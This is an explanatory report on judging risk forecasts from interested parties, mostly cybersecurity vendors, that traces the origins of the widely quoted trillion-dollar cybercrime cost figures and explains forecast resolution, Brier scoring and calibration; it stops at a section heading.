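# Judging risk forecasts from parties with a commercial stake in the outcome

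## What a stake in a forecast is and how a forecast is checked

Many forecasts of danger come from people who gain if the public believes them. Security companies forecast cyberattacks and sell protection against them. AI companies forecast what their systems will do, warn about it, and raise money to build the next ones. Groups that campaign against a risk need donors who take the risk seriously. The forecasts may still be true, and the people with something to gain are often the ones who know most. But anyone who sets a budget or writes a law has to decide how much to believe, and the obvious way is to compare these forecasters' past predictions with what happened. Cybersecurity is a good place to start because its companies publish predictions every year, so there are many past ones to check.

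Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files until the victim pays. Halcyon, a company that sells protection against it, listed "The Number of Attacks Will Go Up" as its first prediction for 2026 in the slide deck *Deconstructing Ransomware Operations* (2026). Halcyon gave no figure or probability for the rise and did not say which count of attacks would show whether the prediction was right. On the next slide, it advised its audience to deploy "advanced protection".

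Almahmoud, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *A holistic and proactive approach to forecasting cyber threats*, also expected more ransomware, with growth probably slowing after 2022. They are mostly university computer scientists (one lists an address at Huawei's Canadian arm) and had no ransomware protection to sell. They trained a statistical model on a public list of about 15,000 major cyber incidents and projected 42 kinds of attack month by month to March 2025.

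Anyone with the same list of incidents can look up March 2025 and check how accurate the academics' forecast was. That is a better reason to trust them than the fact that they sell nothing.

### Stakes, and how they get into a forecast

A stake is anything a forecaster gains or loses when others believe its forecast. An interested forecaster is a person or organization with such a stake, whether or not it is sincere. The most obvious gain is sales, which is what a vendor (a company that sells security products or services) stands to gain. Other gains are investment, donations, reputation, and rules that suit the forecaster better than its rivals.

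Reputation matters because it can give even forecasters with nothing to sell a stake in their forecasts. The *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027* (2025), from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, also says that ransomware is increasing. The Centre is a public body with no product, but a government agency that tracks a threat presumably finds its budget easier to defend when the threat is growing. Academics want citations, and Almahmoud and colleagues were presenting their own forecasting tool. It is therefore more useful to ask how large a forecaster's stake is, and whether it favours overstating or understating the risk, than to divide forecasters into those with a stake and those without. A company that makes a risky product, for example, may gain from playing the risk down.

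A stake can affect what a forecaster sincerely believes, what it chooses to publish, or whether it deliberately exaggerates. People usually think of exaggeration, in which the forecaster announces a worse outcome than it expects. Evidence of this would be a difference between what the forecaster says in public and what it says or does in private, but outsiders seldom see what happens in private.

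A forecaster with a commercial stake probably believes the forecast more often than not. Someone who works with ransomware victims every day can easily picture the next one. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (Roque, 2018) lists among security analysts' biases a preference for vivid, personal information over abstract information, and too much reliance on examples that come easily to mind. An analyst's job can supply those examples, and the salary can discourage the analyst from questioning the forecast. *Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022) reports interviews with 15 chief information security officers, who run security inside companies that buy it, and six other senior leaders. It concludes that these officers see themselves as protectors in a precarious position, and that this motivates self-serving actions, which it calls "cyber sophistry". Da Silva and Jensen found the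 interviewees through their own professional contacts and did not measure anyone's forecasts, but the study suggests that the buyer's own expert, as well as the seller, may have a stake in the threat.

Selection can skew a set of published forecasts without any dishonesty or self-deception. Suppose ten analysts at a company each write down an honest forecast and the marketing department publishes the two most alarming. Both published forecasts are sincere, but the published set is skewed. Readers can't detect this by studying the two forecasts, however closely, unless they know about the other eight.

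A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still be right. ESET, an antivirus vendor, tracks the websites on which ransomware gangs name their victims. Late in 2025, it projected that the year's total would be 40% above 2024's. A later count in ITWeb, apparently ESET's own, showed a rise of 50%, so the projection was too low even though ESET had a reason to aim high. This was an easy test, since ESET had data to the end of November. People with no stake make mistakes too, because the mental shortcuts that Roque describes don't depend on wanting a particular answer. A stake is a reason to discount a forecast, but not to believe the opposite. The size of the discount depends on how much likelier the forecaster would be to make the forecast if it were true than if it were false.

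### What makes a forecast checkable

Resolution means deciding, by a rule fixed in advance, whether a forecast came true. To be resolved, a forecast needs a defined event, a date, a probability, and an agreed source for the outcome. Halcyon's prediction has an approximate date. A checkable version might be that there is an 80% chance that Ransomware.live, a site that collects the gangs' postings, will list at least 10% more victims for 2026 than for 2025.

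The event in a forecast can be hard to define. One of the 2026 predictions from WatchGuard, another vendor, is "Crypto-Ransomware Goes Extinct", meaning that criminals will stop encrypting files and threaten to expose them instead. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security counts theft and extortion without encryption as ransomware, so by its definition WatchGuard's prediction could come true even if ransomware doubled that year.

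The source for the outcome matters just as much, as counts of ransomware in 2025 show. GuidePoint, a security firm, found 58% more victims than the year before, according to MES Computing's *AI‑Powered Ransomware To Explode In 2026 After Brief 2025 Slowdown* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Ransomware attacks jumped more than 50% in 2025, report finds* gives a rise of more than 50%, from the security firm Emsisoft. TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 8%, apparently from the vendor Malwarebytes. Halcyon (2026), in a paper for security chiefs, put the yearly increase in known attacks at 13%, possibly over a different twelve months. A forecast of "30% more ransomware in 2025" would be too low by the first two counts and too high by the other two.

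Some of these counts measure the number of victims named on leak sites, where gangs post stolen data, rather than the number of attacks. ITWeb points out that these sites name only victims who refused to pay. If more victims refuse, the sites will list more names even when the number of attacks stays flat.

Forecasts often express probabilities in words. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) reports a forecast by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in ransomware attacks on British critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast is better than most because it specifies an event and a date, and a reader can guess the probability. But it gives no test for what counts as AI-powered, and victims of such attacks often don't disclose them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security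 matches its probability words to approximate percentages, which it says are "not derived via statistical analysis". However, its main judgment is that ransomware will remain a "significant threat" for two years, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove this wrong.

Vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether two forecasters disagree. In *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026), Bob McArdle of the vendor TrendAI expects AI to make ransomware more dangerous and more profitable within a year. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence and security research institute RUSI, calls widespread criminal use of AI agents unlikely unless existing methods become much less profitable. Both forecasts could turn out true if gangs use AI for chores such as writing phishing emails but still run the attacks themselves.

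Fixing the rule in advance also guards against self-grading, in which forecasters judge whether their own forecasts came true. Almahmoud and colleagues did well on openness but less well on avoiding self-grading. They tested their model on 36 months of past data and reported an average error of 0.25, on a scale they had modified, where forecasting 100 attacks when 60 happen gives an error of 0.25. But they had chosen the model's settings to minimize the error on those same months, so the figure makes the model look more accurate than it is. The fair test is the model's error over the period to March 2025, for which they could not have seen the data.

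### Scoring forecasts

How much credit a forecast earns once it has resolved depends first on the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Ransomware incidents known to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have grown by an average of 26% a year since 2021, a figure based partly on estimated totals. Given that growth, a person with no expertise would predict, as Halcyon did, that "the number of attacks will go up". Halcyon deserves a little credit because the forecast looks right so far, with activity up 23% in the third quarter of 2026 by the security firm NCC Group's count (Campus Technology, *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3*, 2026).

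The Brier score turns this into arithmetic. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are three invented forecasts for one year, with invented base rates:

| Event | Stated probability | Base rate | Outcome | Squared gap |
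|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak sites name more victims than last year | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ransomware closes a major port for a week | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.49 |
| A large country bans ransom payments | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, so the Brier score is 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, but using the base rates as forecasts would have scored (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3, or 0.02. Nearly all of the forecaster's score comes from the port, where they gave a 70% chance to something that happens about one year in ten.

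One miss does not prove that 70% was too high, since events with a true probability of 70% fail to happen three times in ten. The test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Over a long run, about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives 70% should happen. If only 40% do, the forecaster is overstating their probability. The three forecasts in the table average 60% and only one of the three events happened, which suggests overstatement, but three forecasts are far too few to tell. Checking calibration takes at least dozens of forecasts with stated probabilities, and a vendor that publishes three predictions a year, without probabilities, will not produce them soon.

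Calibration also explains what a probability means for an event that can happen only once. Roque distinguishes two meanings of probability: how often something happens over many trials, and how strongly a person believes it will happen. Most of the forecasts in this report are of the second kind. Pooling many of them lets us compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened.

Exaggerating a risk worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. Announcing 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21, while announcing 70% gives 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.49, or 0.37. In general, announcing q when the belief is p adds (q − p)² to the expected score, so forecasters get the best expected score by announcing what they believe. This discourages exaggeration only if the forecaster cares about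 the score. The penalty has no effect if announcing 70% brings in customers and nobody keeps score.

### Forecasts and estimates of the present

A forecast concerns something that has not happened yet, whereas a yearly loss figure ("ransomware cost the world so much in 2025") is an estimate of the present or recent past. The estimate can be just as uncertain, because victims hide their losses, but waiting will not settle it. The distinction matters because many forecasts are estimates with a growth rate applied. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Ransomware Remains a Top 10 AI Threat in 2026* adds 30% to its estimate of $57 billion in ransomware damage for 2025 to get a forecast of $74 billion for 2026. If the true figure for 2025 was $20 billion, the forecast would be $48 billion too high even if damage did grow by 30%. And if the only figure for 2026 comes from the same firm using the same method,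 the forecast will appear to have come true.

Organisations also have a stake in estimates of the losses they prevent, because they gain if the figure is large. Halcyon's *ROC STAR REPORT* (2026) advertises more than $67.5 million in breach costs prevented in a single month, assuming that each incident would have cost $4.5 million, which works out at 15 incidents. Halcyon's slide deck gave the average recovery cost as $5.13 million, which would have raised the total to about $77 million. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sent out 336 early warnings of ransomware in a year and estimates that they saved up to 18 million Canadian dollars, or about 54,000 per warning. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since many of the warnings may have concerned small organisations or attacks that would have failed anyway, but both rest on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

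### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to a vendor's yearly predictions and to an AI company's warnings:

1. Who gains if people believe the forecast, and how?
2. What exactly did the forecaster say?
3. What happened, and according to whom?
4. What else could explain the error?

When a forecast fails and the forecaster had something to sell, people tend not to look for other causes. Roque sorts the things that can go wrong with a security prediction under five headings: the tool, the method, the analyst, the adversary and the context. A commercial stake belongs mainly under the analyst. A bad count of attacks is a fault in the tool, and drawing a straight line through three good years is a fault in the method. Changes in criminals' habits fall under the adversary, and police raids or wars that nobody could have put in the model fall under the context.

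Defenders also react to warnings, and sometimes this prevents the predicted disaster. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, for example, sends its warnings to prevent attacks. But anyone whose warning failed can claim that people listened, so the claim should count only where there is evidence that people acted on the warning and that acting helped.

The person checking a forecast has biases too. Roque notes that people overstate how accurate their past judgments were, and that after an event they think it was more foreseeable than it was. Forecasters who grade themselves therefore tend to be too generous. When someone else does the grading, the forecaster may be unfairly blamed for missing an event that only seems obvious in hindsight.

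A pattern across many forecasts would suggest that the stake influenced them. The errors would lean in the direction that makes the forecaster money, and would be larger than those of people who had the same data and less to gain.

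## Two headline figures for the cost of cybercrime

For more than fifteen years, officials and security companies have quoted two figures to show how serious cybercrime is. McAfee, which sells antivirus software, announced in 2009 that data theft and cybercrime had cost companies $1 trillion in one year. Cybersecurity Ventures, which publishes cybersecurity research and a magazine, forecast in 2016 that cybercrime would cost the world $6 trillion a year by 2021, and later forecast $10.5 trillion for 2025. McAfee gains customers when companies fear hackers, and security firms sponsor Cybersecurity Ventures' reports. Neither figure is based on good data, and the error in each can be traced to a specific step.

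### McAfee's trillion dollars

In 2008 McAfee commissioned a report on how the economic downturn was affecting data theft, and put a public relations official, Sal Viveros, in charge. According to Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), writing for the investigative news organisation ProPublica, a marketing company surveyed about 1,000 executives worldwide. Researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers, did follow-up interviews and helped write the report, which McAfee released at Davos in January 2009. The surveyed companies had lost an average of $4.6 million in intellectual property each.

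The $1 trillion figure does not appear in the report. McAfee put it in the press release, in the headline and in a quotation from its chief executive, and did not explain it publicly. When the ProPublica journalists asked three years later, Viveros said that a group of technology, marketing and sales staff had multiplied the average loss per company by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. At $4.6 million per company, a $1 trillion loss implies about 217,000 companies, or about 217 for each one surveyed. The total also depends on which companies the staff considered similar, and including more would have raised it proportionally.

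Researchers whose names lent the report authority objected to the number. "I was really kind of appalled when the number came out," said Eugene Spafford, who headed the Purdue centre. Jackie Rees Ulmer, also at Purdue, saw a draft of the press release a few days early, objected, and "almost certainly" told McAfee that the number was unsupportable. Viveros says nobody at Purdue told McAfee this. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering listed among the report's contributors, learned of the figure only after the announcement and called its intellectual quality "below abysmal".

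Barack Obama used it anyway, in a speech on cybersecurity in May 2009, though he said "up to" $1 trillion where McAfee had said "more than". The government review that accompanied the speech cited the press release in a footnote. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, told Maass and Rajagopalan that the figure had seemed sound because of its apparent link to Purdue, and that she was surprised to find no proven method behind it. In 2012 Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, repeated the figure while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law, and so did two senators sponsoring the bill. These officials wanted a law or a policy, though they didn't sell antivirus software, and the university's name made a company's marketing figure look like independent research.

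Alexander also credited Symantec, another antivirus vendor, with an estimate that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year. Maass and Rajagopalan tried to trace the figure. Symantec had attributed it to a legal paper that does not contain it, and one of its consultants said the footnote should have cited a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said the number was not its own and pointed to a Justice Department document, which credited the US Trade Representative. The Trade Representative's office suggested it was an industry figure and pointed to a paper from the US Chamber of Commerce, which credited the FBI.

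In 2013 McAfee paid for a new study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS estimated a range of $300 billion to $1 trillion, which made the old estimate the upper limit. In 2020 McAfee went back to $1 trillion, this time based on a survey of 1,500 companies. Morgan (2020), in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime*, complained that this was much too low. Steve Morgan, the founder of Cybersecurity Ventures, had noticed that McAfee's own marketing quoted his company's forecast of $6 trillion for 2021.

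### Why surveys of losses come out too high

McAfee's method would have been risky even without the sales staff's involvement. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how a single answer can produce an enormous total. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people what they lost to identity theft and scale the answers up to a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so each dollar of claimed losses adds $200,000 to the estimate. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion, even if the other 999 lost nothing.

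The $10 billion estimate is correct if 200,000 people in the population each lost $50,000. If the person actually lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the estimate is $9 billion too high. An error in the other direction can't offset this, because a victim of a $5,000 theft can at most fail to report the loss, which lowers the estimate by $1 billion. Reported losses can't go below zero but have no upper limit, so mistakes and lies raise the average more than they lower it.

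A few bad answers can distort a survey's estimate of total losses because losses are very uneven. A 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner found a median loss of $200 and a mean of $857, which means that a small number of people reported most of the money. Victims are also rare. If 2% of people have suffered a crime, a survey of 1,000 will find about 20 victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if those victims' losses are as unequal as American wealth, about half of the total will come from one person. If only 1% of people have suffered the crime and 1% habitually make things up, as much as half of the reported losses could be invented. If victims are five times as likely as others to answer the survey, the estimated number of victims will be about five times too high.

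This has happened to organisations with nothing to sell. In its 2006 survey of identity theft, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, discarded two of nearly 5,000 responses because they did not look like identity theft. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. The Commission's estimate of the yearly cost fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008, and it is hard to believe that identity theft fell by two-thirds and then more than tripled. So a vendor that publishes an inflated survey result may have made the same mistake as a government agency. Its commercial stake is more likely to show in whether it checks a suspiciously large answer before publishing the total. In McAfee's calculation, one executive who overstated a loss by $100 million would have added about $22 billion to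 the total.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the surveys, which is a little stronger than their argument supports. Their own mathematics implies that surveys can come out too low, because a sample of 1,000 people will usually miss the people with the very largest losses. Surveys also miss breaches that companies hide or never discover. However, where researchers could count another way, the surveys did come out high. Gartner's estimate of how many people fall for phishing was about ten times what three other research teams, including Florêncio and Herley, found without using surveys.

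SecurityWeek's *The Myth Of That $1 Trillion Cybercrime Figure* attacked Symantec's estimate that cybercrime cost consumers $388 billion a year, $274 billion of it in lost time. Symantec replied that its survey used a standard method, and that governments estimate household spending in much the same way. But nearly every household spends money and can say roughly how much, whereas few people suffer a large loss from cybercrime. Symantec's pollsters surveyed almost 20,000 people across 24 countries, an average of about 830 per country. Perhaps only a few dozen people in each country would have had a serious loss to report.

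### Counting one crime at a time

Britain had its own version of the trillion-dollar figure. In February 2011 Detica, a subsidiary of the arms and security company BAE, estimated in a report for the Cabinet Office that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, or 1.8% of national income. It assigned £3 billion of this to citizens, £3 billion to the government and £21 billion to companies, mainly through espionage and the theft of business secrets. Many experts and journalists disbelieved the £21 billion figure. The chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence then asked a group of academics, including Ross Anderson, to work out what was known about the cost of cybercrime.

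The result was Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012). They went through cybercrime one type at a time, using whatever source was best for each, such as banks' records of card fraud or studies of criminals' own earnings. They kept the money that victims lose apart from the money that everyone spends on defence. Where they had only a British or only a global figure, they converted it by assuming that Britain makes up 5% of the world economy. Anderson and several others repeated the exercise seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Both studies express the costs per citizen per year:

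| Type of cost | Example | 2012 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old crimes that have moved online | Tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars | Low hundreds |
| Crimes that the internet has transformed | Payment card fraud | A few tens of dollars | Tens of dollars |
| New crimes that need a computer | Fake antivirus software | Tens of cents | Tens of cents |
| Defence and clean-up | Antivirus, repairing infected PCs | Tens of dollars | Tens of dollars |

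These figures are orders of magnitude, and even at that level the 2012 study is not quite consistent, since its abstract puts card fraud and similar crimes at "a few" dollars and its conclusion at a few tens. Still, it is clear enough that people spend far more on protecting themselves from the new crimes than the criminals make from them. The botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world spent roughly a billion dollars on blocking spam. Both studies recommend spending less on antivirus software and more on catching criminals, which an antivirus vendor would be unlikely to recommend because it has more to lose than the academics did.

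The cost of cybercrime also depends on what counts as cybercrime. Nearly all of the tax and welfare fraud in the table is people lying on forms about their income or circumstances, as they did when the forms were on paper. By 2012 most of those forms were online, so the fraud fell under the European Commission's definition of cybercrime. In Britain it came to about $14 billion, compared with $210 million for online card fraud. Anderson and colleagues refused to print totals because they expected people to quote them without the caveats. But the global estimates in their table add up to about $225 billion, two-thirds of it from tax and welfare fraud.

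The table's biggest weakness may be that it has no line for stolen business secrets, which made up most of Detica's estimate. When a thief copies the design of a drug, the owner still has it, and the cost to the owner depends on whether a rival manages to make and sell the drug. Nobody knows how often that happens. Leaving the category out in effect counts it as zero, which is surely too low, but Detica had no good way to arrive at £21 billion either.

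### Where the $3 trillion came from

Cybersecurity Ventures' forecasts start from a much larger number. In *Hackerpocalypse*, Morgan (2016) predicted that the yearly cost of cybercrime would double from $3 trillion in 2015 to $6 trillion in 2021. Herjavec Group, which sponsored the report, sells managed security services.

In *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* (2021), Gary Warner, an academic who writes about cybercrime, traced the $3 trillion to a January 2016 blog post by a Microsoft manager, which Cybersecurity Ventures had cited in a footnote. In one sentence of the post, the manager attributed the estimate that cybercrime costs $3 trillion worldwide to the World Economic Forum, without mentioning 2015 or any other year. Another Microsoft employee, Dhakad, dated the Forum's estimate to January 2014 in a footnote, so it can't have been a measurement of 2015.

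The number came from *Risk and Responsibility in a Hyperconnected World*, a report the Forum published with the consulting firm McKinsey, where it referred to something else. According to the passage Warner quotes, technologies such as cloud computing and big data could create between $9.6 trillion and $21.6 trillion of value for the world economy. The report then describes a scenario in which attackers outpace defenders, governments and companies respond with restrictive rules, and the rules slow innovation. The "aggregate economic impact" of this scenario would be around $3 trillion.

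Warner reads this as a total for the six years to 2020, or about $500 billion a year. The loss was wealth that new technology would have failed to create, not money stolen or spent on repairs, and it would happen only in that scenario. Warner says the scenario would take new regulations, but the passage also mentions companies' own policies. *Hackerpocalypse* presents the number as the actual damage from crime in one year, although it was originally a possible loss of future growth over several years.

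According to SandHill, a business technology site, Cybersecurity Ventures' 2016 report also cited a lower estimate from the insurance market Lloyd's, which had put the cost to businesses at $400 billion a year, including disruption after attacks. The forecast for 2025 is 3.5 times the 2015 figure. The same growth from Lloyd's estimate would have given $1.4 trillion for 2025 instead of $10.5 trillion.

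Organizations that the number had come from then repeated it. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2020* quoted the $6 trillion and credited Cybersecurity Ventures, and Morgan presented this as a sign that the Forum agreed. Microsoft repeated the whole series, from $3 trillion to $10.5 trillion, in *Building a safer world with our partners*, a post introducing a new set of security services. Microsoft, the Forum and McAfee's marketing are all repeating the same misreading, so their apparent agreement does not confirm the figure.

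Carelessness could explain this, and there is no evidence that anyone involved knew the number was wrong. The commercial stake probably mattered because it removed the reason to check. If the misreading had made cybercrime look ten times smaller, a sponsor or a reader in the security business would have complained, as Morgan did about McAfee's estimate. Eric Cole, whose consultancy sponsored the 2025 report, says in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) that telling people cybercrime is "a trillion dollar problem" wakes them up.

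### Fifteen per cent a year, then two and a half

In 2020 Morgan forecast that the cost would grow by 15% a year and reach $10.5 trillion in 2025. The calculation is compound interest on the $6 trillion for 2021:

6 × 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 10.49

Morgan published this in late 2020, so the starting point was also a forecast, for a year that had not begun. Morgan attributed the growth to recent increases in cybercrime, more hacking by hostile states and organised gangs, and a tenfold increase in the number of targets attackers can reach. These are reasons to expect growth, but they don't explain why the rate should be 15%. The forecast would have been $8.8 trillion at 10% and $12.4 trillion at 20%.

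The 2025 report, which Braue wrote for Cybersecurity Ventures, cuts the growth rate to 2.5% a year, which raises the cost from $10.5 trillion to $12.2 trillion by 2031. Braue attributes the slowdown to greater attention from law enforcement and to the size of cybercrime, which is now so large that its growth must level off because "there is only so much money to steal". Cybersecurity Ventures (2026) attributes it to the underground economy maturing.

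Growth has to slow at some point. At 15% a year, the cost would have reached $24 trillion by 2031, about four-fifths of the size of the American economy in 2025. But neither explanation includes any data, and a limit on the money available to steal would restrain only part of the total. Cybersecurity Ventures also counts lost productivity, legal costs, damaged reputations and the work of restoring systems, which could keep rising even if there were nothing left to steal. Its *Ransomware Damage To Cost The World $74B In 2026* (2026) implies that ransomware costs will grow by 30% this year. The two forecasts are compatible because ransomware makes up less than 1% of the supposed total, but it is then unclear what the other 99% consists of. Warner asked the same question in 2021, when ransomware's share was a third of 1%.

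The firm deserves some credit for lowering the rate, since a forecaster who wanted only the most frightening number would have kept the 15%. It may also have seen that the old rate would eventually produce absurd totals.

The figures for past years also disagree. A press release for the 2025 report, from Cybersecurity Ventures (2025), puts the cost of cybercrime in 2020 at around $1 trillion. If the cost had grown steadily from the firm's $3 trillion in 2015 to its $6 trillion in 2021, it would have been about $5.3 trillion in 2020. McAfee also estimated $1 trillion in 2020, in the report that Morgan called a vast underestimate. *Estimated annual cost of cybercrime worldwide ($ trillion)* (Wanyoike, 2025), published in Kenya's *Star* newspaper, gives $1.16 trillion for 2019, $2.95 trillion for 2020 and $5.49 trillion for 2021, an almost fivefold rise in two years. Because the figures for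 2020 differ by a factor of three or five, comparing a forecast for that year with "the outcome" requires choosing which estimate to believe.

### The 2025 forecast against reported losses

The best-known count of actual losses comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion. Another $3 billion went to criminals who tricked businesses into sending payments to the wrong account.

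Most of these losses are American, so a comparison with a global forecast needs some scaling. The United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy. If it suffers about a quarter of the world's cybercrime, the figures for 2025 compare like this:

| Source | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | $21 billion | $84 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America, adding unreported losses | $148 billion | $590 billion |
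| Cybersecurity Ventures' forecast | $2.6 trillion | $10.5 trillion |

Reported losses are only a minimum. An unknown number of victims never tell the FBI, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*, and those who do may leave out most of the cost. The FBI recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses from 3,611 complaints, or about $9,000 each. It calls the total "artificially low" because some victims report no amount and the figures normally exclude lost business, staff time and outside help. At Halcyon's average recovery cost of $5.13 million, those attacks would have cost $18.5 billion, nearly as much as all the losses in the FBI's report combined. Halcyon sells ransomware protection and its average is probably high, but the true figure must be far above $32 million.

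So the FBI's total understates losses. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaigning group, tried to allow for unreported crime. Its estimates, as given in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), are about seven times the FBI's, both overall and for cryptocurrency and AI-related fraud separately. It seems to have multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same number, in effect assuming that victims report about one dollar in seven. For Cybersecurity Ventures' forecast to be right, they would have to report less than one dollar in a hundred. The forecast implies losses of nearly $18,000 per American household, compared with $1,009 in the Federation's estimate.

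Cybersecurity Ventures can also reply that it measures something broader. Its definition covers intellectual property, reputation, productivity and much else that victims don't report to the FBI, so the two totals should differ. It is hard to say by how much, because the firm doesn't publish a breakdown. The figures Braue mentions fall far short of $10.5 trillion. They include more than $1 trillion in scam losses worldwide, $51 billion in cryptocurrency crime, and an average cost of $4.88 million for a data breach, from a survey of 604 organisations. Even if we accept the $1 trillion for scams, making up the rest would take about 1.9 million breaches a year at that average cost.

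Some of the broader costs are also not losses to the world as a whole. If customers leave a hacked bank for a rival, the rival gains their business. Counting the damage to the hacked bank's reputation as a global cost ignores that gain.

Participants in an online forum discussion, *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, tried to estimate the total from criminals' income. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, had estimated illegal ones at $5 billion to $20 billion a year. One participant guessed that about a third of cybercrime uses cryptocurrency, and so arrived at $15 billion to $60 billion. Using Chainalysis's later figure of $51 billion would raise that to about $150 billion, or roughly one-seventieth of $10.5 trillion. This method leaves out all other costs, so it gives another lower bound. Another participant thought the total might reach a few trillion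 if it included all security spending and the value of everything people would do if they didn't have to worry about cybercrime. The participant argued, however, that this would be like including every cashier's salary in the cost of shoplifting.

Insurers should be able to provide a better check, because they see documents before they pay. But Florêncio and Herley quote an executive at the insurer Chubb who said in 2010 that the industry had "no expected loss data". Lloyd's $400 billion figure, from 2015, was an estimate of the worldwide cost, not a sum of claims. A sum of claims would leave out the losses of everyone without a policy, so it would give a more reliable minimum but not the total.

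### Whether the forecast can be resolved

Cybersecurity Ventures' forecast has both a date and a number, which many security predictions don't, but there is no agreed source for the outcome. Morgan concedes that no governing body produces official figures for the cost of cybercrime. The article in which he says this directs readers to the firm's own report, at a web address beginning "OfficialCybercrime". The firm does not seem to have measured the outcome itself. In August 2026, eight months after the end of 2025, it was still saying that cybercrime had been "on track" to cost $10.5 trillion that year. The same month, it described the figure as one it had been "compounding upward" from $3 trillion.

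Nobody can therefore resolve the forecast by a rule fixed in advance. The true cost in 2025 might conceivably have been $10.5 trillion under some very broad definition, but the forecast would then have been right by accident, because its starting point measured something else. Given the comparison with reported losses, the figure is much more likely to be several times too high.

The growth rates are easier to test than the level, at least roughly, because the FBI has counted complaints in a similar way for years. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 32% a year, which is twice the 15% that Cybersecurity Ventures forecast. The $3 trillion the firm started from was exaggerated, but on this evidence its growth forecast was too low, even though it had a commercial reason to overstate growth. Some of the rise in reported losses may, however,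 come from more victims reporting.

The new forecast of 2.5% a year can be tested in the same way. If reported losses grew at that rate, they would reach about $24 billion in 2031. If they instead grow by 26% again, as they did in 2025, the FBI's figure for 2026 will already be above $24 billion.

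## Security companies' yearly predictions and how they are graded

Every autumn, security companies publish lists of the threats they expect in the coming year. Each list contains several predictions, and some companies grade their own a year later. The lists therefore give readers something closer to a track record than they get from a single figure like the trillion-dollar cost of cybercrime.

Companies are already publishing their security predictions for 2027. Google (2026) released its list on 11 November. A week later, SpyCloud, which sells data about stolen passwords, warned about stolen logins for AI services and attacks that get past two-step login (Underhill, *SpyCloud Warns of AI and Identity Threats in 2027*, 2026). SailPoint, which sells software that controls who can use which company systems, made predictions about AI agents' access to those systems (Pogorelec, *In 2027, "the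 agent did it" stops being an excuse*, 2026). TrendAI published its forecast at the start of December (Gibson, *Security threats to look out for in 2027*, 2026).

SpyCloud and SailPoint both predict trouble in the area where they sell protection. That could reflect what their staff know best, but Ignacio Sbampato, who oversaw ESET's predictions as its chief business officer, describes commercial influences too. In *Cybersecurity Predictions Are a Window into a Vendor’s Roadmap and Business Priorities*, on Security Boulevard, he says that vendors start publishing in October or November because their customers are then planning next year's budgets. He adds that research shapes the lists, but so do "messaging discipline, positioning, and business priorities".

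Sbampato gives the example of an unnamed vendor whose AI product investigates security alerts. The vendor predicted that automatic repair of security problems would become standard, which Sbampato reads as preparing customers for its next product. It also predicted that companies would move money away from an older kind of automation software, which amounts to telling customers where to find the budget for the vendor's own software. Sbampato thinks established companies' prediction lists have more substance than newcomers' because established companies have more data and more internal debate.

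Trend Micro, another vendor, argues that the lists are still worth reading. Its *Be An Informed Skeptic About Security Predictions* mocks companies' forecasts of thousandfold growth in the threats their own products counter, but it also argues that a vendor with many customers and a large research team can see things that a disinterested outsider can't. It says vendors should explain what they base each prediction on.

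### What 238 predictions were about

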